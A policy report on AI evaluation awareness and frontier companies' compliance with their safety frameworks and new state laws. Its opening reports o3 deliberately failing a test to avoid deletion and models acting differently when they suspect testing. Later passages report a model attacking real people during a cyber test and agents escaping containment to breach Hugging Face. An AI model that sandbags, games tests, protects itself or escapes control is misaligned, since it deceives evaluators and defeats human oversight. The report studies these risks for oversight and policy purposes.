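A model that suspects it is being tested can mislead evaluators by behaving well during the test and differently afterward, or by performing badly to hide an ability. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a chemistry test in which OpenAI's o3 found a note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers, then deliberately gave enough wrong answers to fail.

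A result that shows no danger is therefore weaker evidence than it appears. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model would misbehave in 1 in 100 real situations but never when it suspects a test. If it mistook all of 1,000 tests for real work, evaluators would expect about 10 cases of misbehavior. If it suspected a test in 96% of the 1,000, only 40 would be informative, and there would be a 67% chance of seeing no misbehavior. More tests of the same kind would help only slowly, because the model would recognize most of those too.

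This is a pessimistic example, since a model can suspect it is being tested without changing what it does. Using tools that examine a model's internal activity, Anthropic found that the suspicion affected a choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic says little about whether the suspicion made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without those estimates, readers cannot tell how far to discount the reassuring results.

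The effect does not always make a model look safer. In OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, models that often reasoned about being tested obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores tended to behave better in real use, so the tests were still useful for comparing models, but they were less reliable for estimating how often any one model would misbehave.

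Bad behavior in a test remains important evidence even if the model thinks the situation is artificial. AISI found this when it investigated why Mythos 5 had attacked real people during a cyber test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often gave invalid reasons for believing its targets were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

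Evaluators can make tests more realistic, compare them with records of real use, and look inside the model for signs that it may have detected a test. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outsiders need deeper access for this reason, including access to a model's internals. An evaluator who can only send prompts and read replies has little chance of distinguishing a safe model from one that behaves well because it has detected the test.

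## Whether companies have kept to their policies

Frontier AI companies have stayed within their safety frameworks partly by doing what they promised and partly by changing their promises. In August 2026, OpenAI paused work on a model that seemed close to its highest cyber threshold, much as its framework required. Six months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its own commitment to pause. Three American states and the European Union have made parts of these voluntary policies legally binding, but none of the American laws requires a company to state how much risk it will accept.

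### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic's original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fall behind. The company later described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed that language. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company "would strongly consider pausing" in cases where the policy does not require it to.

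Anthropic's main reason for changing the policy is that if a careful developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic made the change in anticipation of this situation, which it concedes "has not yet arisen".

Anthropic gave two further reasons when it announced the change. Its tests had left it unsure whether models had crossed its thresholds, which made it hard to persuade governments or competitors to act. It also said some of the protections it would eventually need may be impossible for a company to provide alone. RAND describes its highest level of security for model weights, meant to stop the most capable states, as "currently not possible".

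Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations, both involving a model that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it commits to delay, but only for as long as its lead lasts. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it must match them. It makes no commitment to delay in the situation it was worried about, a close race against a careless competitor.

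thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accuses the company of "basically giving up on hard commitments". Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for GovAI's blog, began with a similar reaction but came to a more favorable view. They see three choices that Anthropic had. It could have kept the commitment and fallen behind, kept it and used an exception to escape it, or dropped it and explained why. They prefer the third because the second would have rewarded Anthropic for arguing that its models added little risk, even when they added a lot.

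Critics also argue that a pause by a leading company would have been a credible warning to the public because pausing is costly, and that a report admitting high risk while defending a release is unlikely to provoke the same response. They say competitors may copy Anthropic's weaker promise without the new reporting that came with it, and that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should be pushing for it harder than it has.

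The honesty argument applies to a promise that Anthropic would have broken, but it does not explain why the company made so few new promises that it could keep regardless of what its competitors did. Williams and Freund suggest promises such as a minimum budget for its safety goals, or board approval for releases above a certain level of ability.

Anthropic left its existing protections in place and has carried out some of the new policy. It has published risk reports, and by April 2026 it had met two goals from its safety roadmap, including launching ambitious security research projects. But in July it narrowed a safeguard introduced in February. It now promises to share complete risk reports with at least 200 employees, rather than all regular-clearance staff, and to give the rest a lightly redacted version. Anthropic cites the sensitivity of some details and the company's growth, but the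 change means fewer people can notice if a public report omits something important.

### Changes made as a rule began to bind

Anthropic has repeatedly revised a requirement around the time it became difficult to meet.

In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had fallen short of its first policy in several ways. It had finished one round of tests three days late, left basic elicitation techniques out of some tests, and designed the tests in one area without the required safety margin. Few companies have published a comparable list of their own failures. The new version of the policy, published at the same time, extended the interval between tests from three months to six and dropped the numerical margin. Anthropic said, plausibly, that the old deadline had encouraged rushed testing and that nobody could yet calculate a reliable margin.

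On May 14, 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4 under its stricter security standard, Anthropic narrowed the range of threats the standard had to protect against. The standard had already excluded insiders working for the most sophisticated states, and it now excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic argued that the dangers in question depended mainly on many people getting around a model's safeguards, so a few employees who might steal the model made little difference.

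The February 2026 change had larger consequences. Under Anthropic's previous policy, once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, the company had to make a written case that it had dealt with the risk of misaligned models. On February 10, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed both the threshold and the requirement. However, Anthropic had just published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which covered much of what the written case would have, without waiting for a model to cross the threshold.

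Each of these changes has a respectable technical reason, and a policy that nobody could amend would soon be useless. But when a company relaxes a rule just as it becomes burdensome to follow, outsiders cannot tell whether the company has learned something that justifies the change or has given in to pressure. The company could largely remove this doubt by applying the looser rule only to models whose training began after the change.

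### Marginal-risk clauses

Anthropic's first policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help to prevent. The second version also allowed this if any competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. In the third version, Anthropic starts from a lower level of protection and promises more only if competitors do the same or it has a clear lead.

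OpenAI added its clause in April 2025, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI attached four conditions. It would first confirm that the risk landscape had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". The public announcement is the most useful condition, because outsiders can check it.

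The others still leave a lot of room to weaken safeguards. For example, the hypothetical Larch's safeguards block 98% of misuse. If a competitor released an equally capable model that blocked only 80%, Larch's developer could cut its own figure to 85% and still be the more protective of the two, but the share of misuse getting through Larch would rise from 2% to 15%. In the risk model from earlier in the report, Larch's added risk would rise from 1 in 12,500 per year to about 1 in 1,700, six times the company's tolerance.

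The change increases the risk from any group that would have used only Larch. The developer would reply that attackers could already use the other model, but the overall risk stays about the same only if they all know about that model and can get access to it. If the competitor later improved its safeguards, Larch would become the model with the weakest safeguards on the market unless its developer promptly reversed the change.

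### How other companies revised their policies

| Company and date | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Required tests for persuasion | Persuasion left out of the tracked risks; marginal-risk clause added |
| xAI, August 2025 | Draft with specific thresholds | Those thresholds removed; limits set on refusals and dishonesty |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | No marginal-risk clause | Clause added, along with a threshold for manipulation |
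| Anthropic, February 2026 | Implied commitment to pause | Delay promised in two situations |
| Meta, April 2026 | Highest threshold for a model that would "uniquely enable" a threat | Threshold for a model that could substantially contribute to one |

Not all of the revisions weaken the policies. Meta's old policy exempted any model whose help was available elsewhere, so its new threshold should cover more models. Google DeepMind loosened its policy in one respect and extended it in another. The clearest common trend is that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the three companies with the most developed frameworks, now make some of their protections depend on what competitors do.

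### OpenAI's pause over Astra

In 2025 OpenAI committed to halt development of any model that reached its Critical threshold until it had adequate safeguards. The first real test of this commitment came in the summer of 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that OpenAI had early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity, and on August 7 paused internal work involving Astra until that work met stricter security requirements. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company also stopped two weeks of reinforcement learning meant to prepare models for release, and put its largest planned training run of that kind on hold.

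On September 1 OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating, the first it had given, and released the model that month with stronger safeguards. The company had acted before it was certain, somewhat to its own disadvantage, which is how an if-then commitment is supposed to work.

However, the pause does not clearly show that OpenAI was following its framework. Its models had breached Hugging Face in July, so the company was under heavy pressure to slow down regardless of what the framework required, though it said the breach was not its only reason. During the pause, OpenAI also announced that it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely dated from 2023. Nobody outside the company had the authority to decide when the new safeguards were good enough to end the pause.

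Accounts also differ on who was applying the framework. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### Missing and late documents

Several companies failed to publish documents they had promised. Six Seoul signatories had no framework when SaferAI did its scoring, and two of them, Mistral and Z.ai, still had none in June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud also had none, but they had never signed the Seoul commitments.

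xAI met the deadline only with a draft, which applied to unspecified future models. It promised a final version within three months and took six. xAI also released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025, without a model report, then published one on August 20. By then the public had been using the model for six weeks, so the report could not inform anyone's decision about whether to use it at launch. xAI did publish a report for Grok 4.1, though only a short one.

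Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a brief model report about three weeks later, followed by a much fuller one. OpenAI published no separate report for GPT-4.1 in April 2025, saying it was not a frontier model. By that reasoning, whether a model needs a report depends on who decides which models count as frontier.

The leading companies have now published most of their missing reports, but Mistral and Z.ai have not published their missing frameworks. A missing document is the easiest kind of broken promise to detect. Outsiders were much less likely to discover the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's biological weapons filters, because nothing in its published documents indicated that the filters were off.

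### What the laws require

| Law | In force | Must a company define acceptable risk? | Outside checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | No. It sets its own capability thresholds and follows its own framework | None required | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | January 1, 2027 | No. Same approach | None required | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
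| Illinois, SB 315 | Mostly January 1, 2027 | No. Same approach | Annual audit from 2028 | $3 million |
| European Union, AI Act and code of practice | August 2, 2025, with fines from August 2, 2026 | Yes, if it signs the code, but it chooses the level | Outside testing, with exceptions | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, follow it, and publish a report when they release a new frontier model. A release like Grok 4's would now be illegal. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* allows fines for companies that break their own frameworks, and only the state's attorney general can sue. According to the National Law Review, companies must update their frameworks within 30 days of any material change and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are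 in imminent danger.

**New York's** legislature passed a bill in June 2025 that would have barred companies from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Courts would then have had to decide how much risk was reasonable. The amended law instead follows the same template as California's (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. The law requires an annual independent audit of developers with more than $500 million in revenue (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Auditors will check whether companies comply "with their own standards" (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026). The penalty in the table comes from da Costa's *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois*, which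 was written before the governor signed the bill.

California has since begun to regulate auditors, though it does not require audits. From 2029, anyone who audits AI companies for compliance with state law must register and cannot audit a company in which they have a financial interest. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* notes that an audit can help reduce a company's legal liability, which gives companies some reason to commission one.

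The European Union's code of practice goes furthest. Companies that sign it must set measurable levels of risk for each major danger, explain why they consider a given level acceptable, and proceed only if the model stays within it. However, they may define the levels by what a model can do, so the code does not require them to state a probability of harm. Signing is optional. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that do not sign must show in some other way that they meet the AI Act's broader duty to assess and reduce serious risks.

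The laws have also led Anthropic and OpenAI to write separate documents for regulators. OpenAI's, the Frontier Governance Framework, covers harmful manipulation, which is close to a danger the company stopped tracking in its voluntary framework. Regulation has therefore restored some of the coverage OpenAI had dropped. But a company with two documents can also put its firm legal commitments in the one for regulators and its more ambitious aims in the voluntary one, where breaking them may carry no penalty.

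Outsiders can see little of companies' first filings with California. Every three months, companies send the state's emergency services office a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, but the state does not publish these summaries. The office's first annual report on safety incidents, due from January 2027, will contain only anonymous, combined figures, according to ZwillGen. Readers will therefore not be able to tell which companies reported incidents.

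### Complaints and enforcement

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first prominent complaint under SB 53. It alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI had treated the model as High for cybersecurity. The group read the framework as requiring safeguards to keep models at that level from deceiving their overseers or sabotaging safety work.

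OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It said the extra protections applied only when a model had both high cyber ability and the ability to work independently over long periods, and that it had clarified this in the model report. The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but did not say whether it would investigate.

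The Hugging Face attack produced a much stronger response. A coalition of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI in August, and the Iowa Attorney General (2026) wrote that the company had failed to confirm that its test environment was actually isolated. California opened a formal investigation in September and soon issued a subpoena. Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, had meanwhile asked California to strengthen it.

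California sued OpenAI on November 16. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public of strict controls and constant oversight but broke its internal policies, and that it missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. The complaint also states that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure counts incidents OpenAI reported, not all of which were necessarily cyberattacks.

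OpenAI told the Associated Press that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. No court has ruled on the allegations.

The state is suing for unfair competition and public nuisance, both under laws much older than SB 53. It is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, compared with a maximum of $1 million under SB 53. It also wants a court order changing how OpenAI works and the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct. Those remedies could cost far more than the fines. Under the unfair competition claim, the state can also rely on everything OpenAI told the public about its safety, including statements outside its framework.

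The Federal Trade Commission is using a similar approach nationally. According to CBS News, it confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, so it could punish a company for misrepresenting its precautions. But it has no federal standard to enforce for how safe a frontier model must be.

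The federal government has otherwise relied on voluntary promises. In late September, leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed an accord with President Trump that commits them to "robust internal controls", according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Trump signed an order in 2025 aimed at blocking state AI safety laws, so the duties described above could still face federal challenges.

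### Whether the law rewards vague policies

Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, says SB 53 requires companies to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. If that is all the law requires, a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less.

Larch's developer, for example, promised that attackers would get usable answers to fewer than 1 in 100 weapons questions. In the first test, they got 6 in 100. Releasing Larch then would have clearly violated the promise. If the company had promised only to "sufficiently reduce" the risk, the same release would have been easy to defend. An auditor in Illinois could check the numerical promise by repeating the test, but could confirm little about the vaguer one except that someone at the company had considered the question. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute is a real example of this problem, since OpenAI's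 unclear wording became part of its defense.

The timing of companies' revisions suggests that California's SB 53 has not been the main cause of vagueness in their policies so far. OpenAI and Google DeepMind added their marginal-risk clauses before the governor signed the law in late September 2025. About eight weeks after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, but the competitive pressure it cited predated the law. Meta made its cyber thresholds more numerical in April 2026, with the law already in force.

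The fines are also too small to explain much of how companies behave. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum for the strictest duties, takes in about $1.4 million a day, so California's maximum fine for one violation is less than a day's revenue. The European maximum, 3% of annual revenue, equals about 11 days' revenue. A company deciding whether to delay a major release would probably worry more about lawsuits, court orders and its reputation.

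Vague promises offer less protection against suits like California's, which relies heavily on what OpenAI told customers and the public. A company that advertises its models as carefully controlled cannot easily defend itself by pointing to loose wording in its framework. Companies still have an incentive to be vague, and it would grow if states raised their fines without setting minimum standards. Lawmakers could counter it by requiring every framework to contain a measurable limit, as the European code does, and by letting a regulator reject limits that are too lenient.
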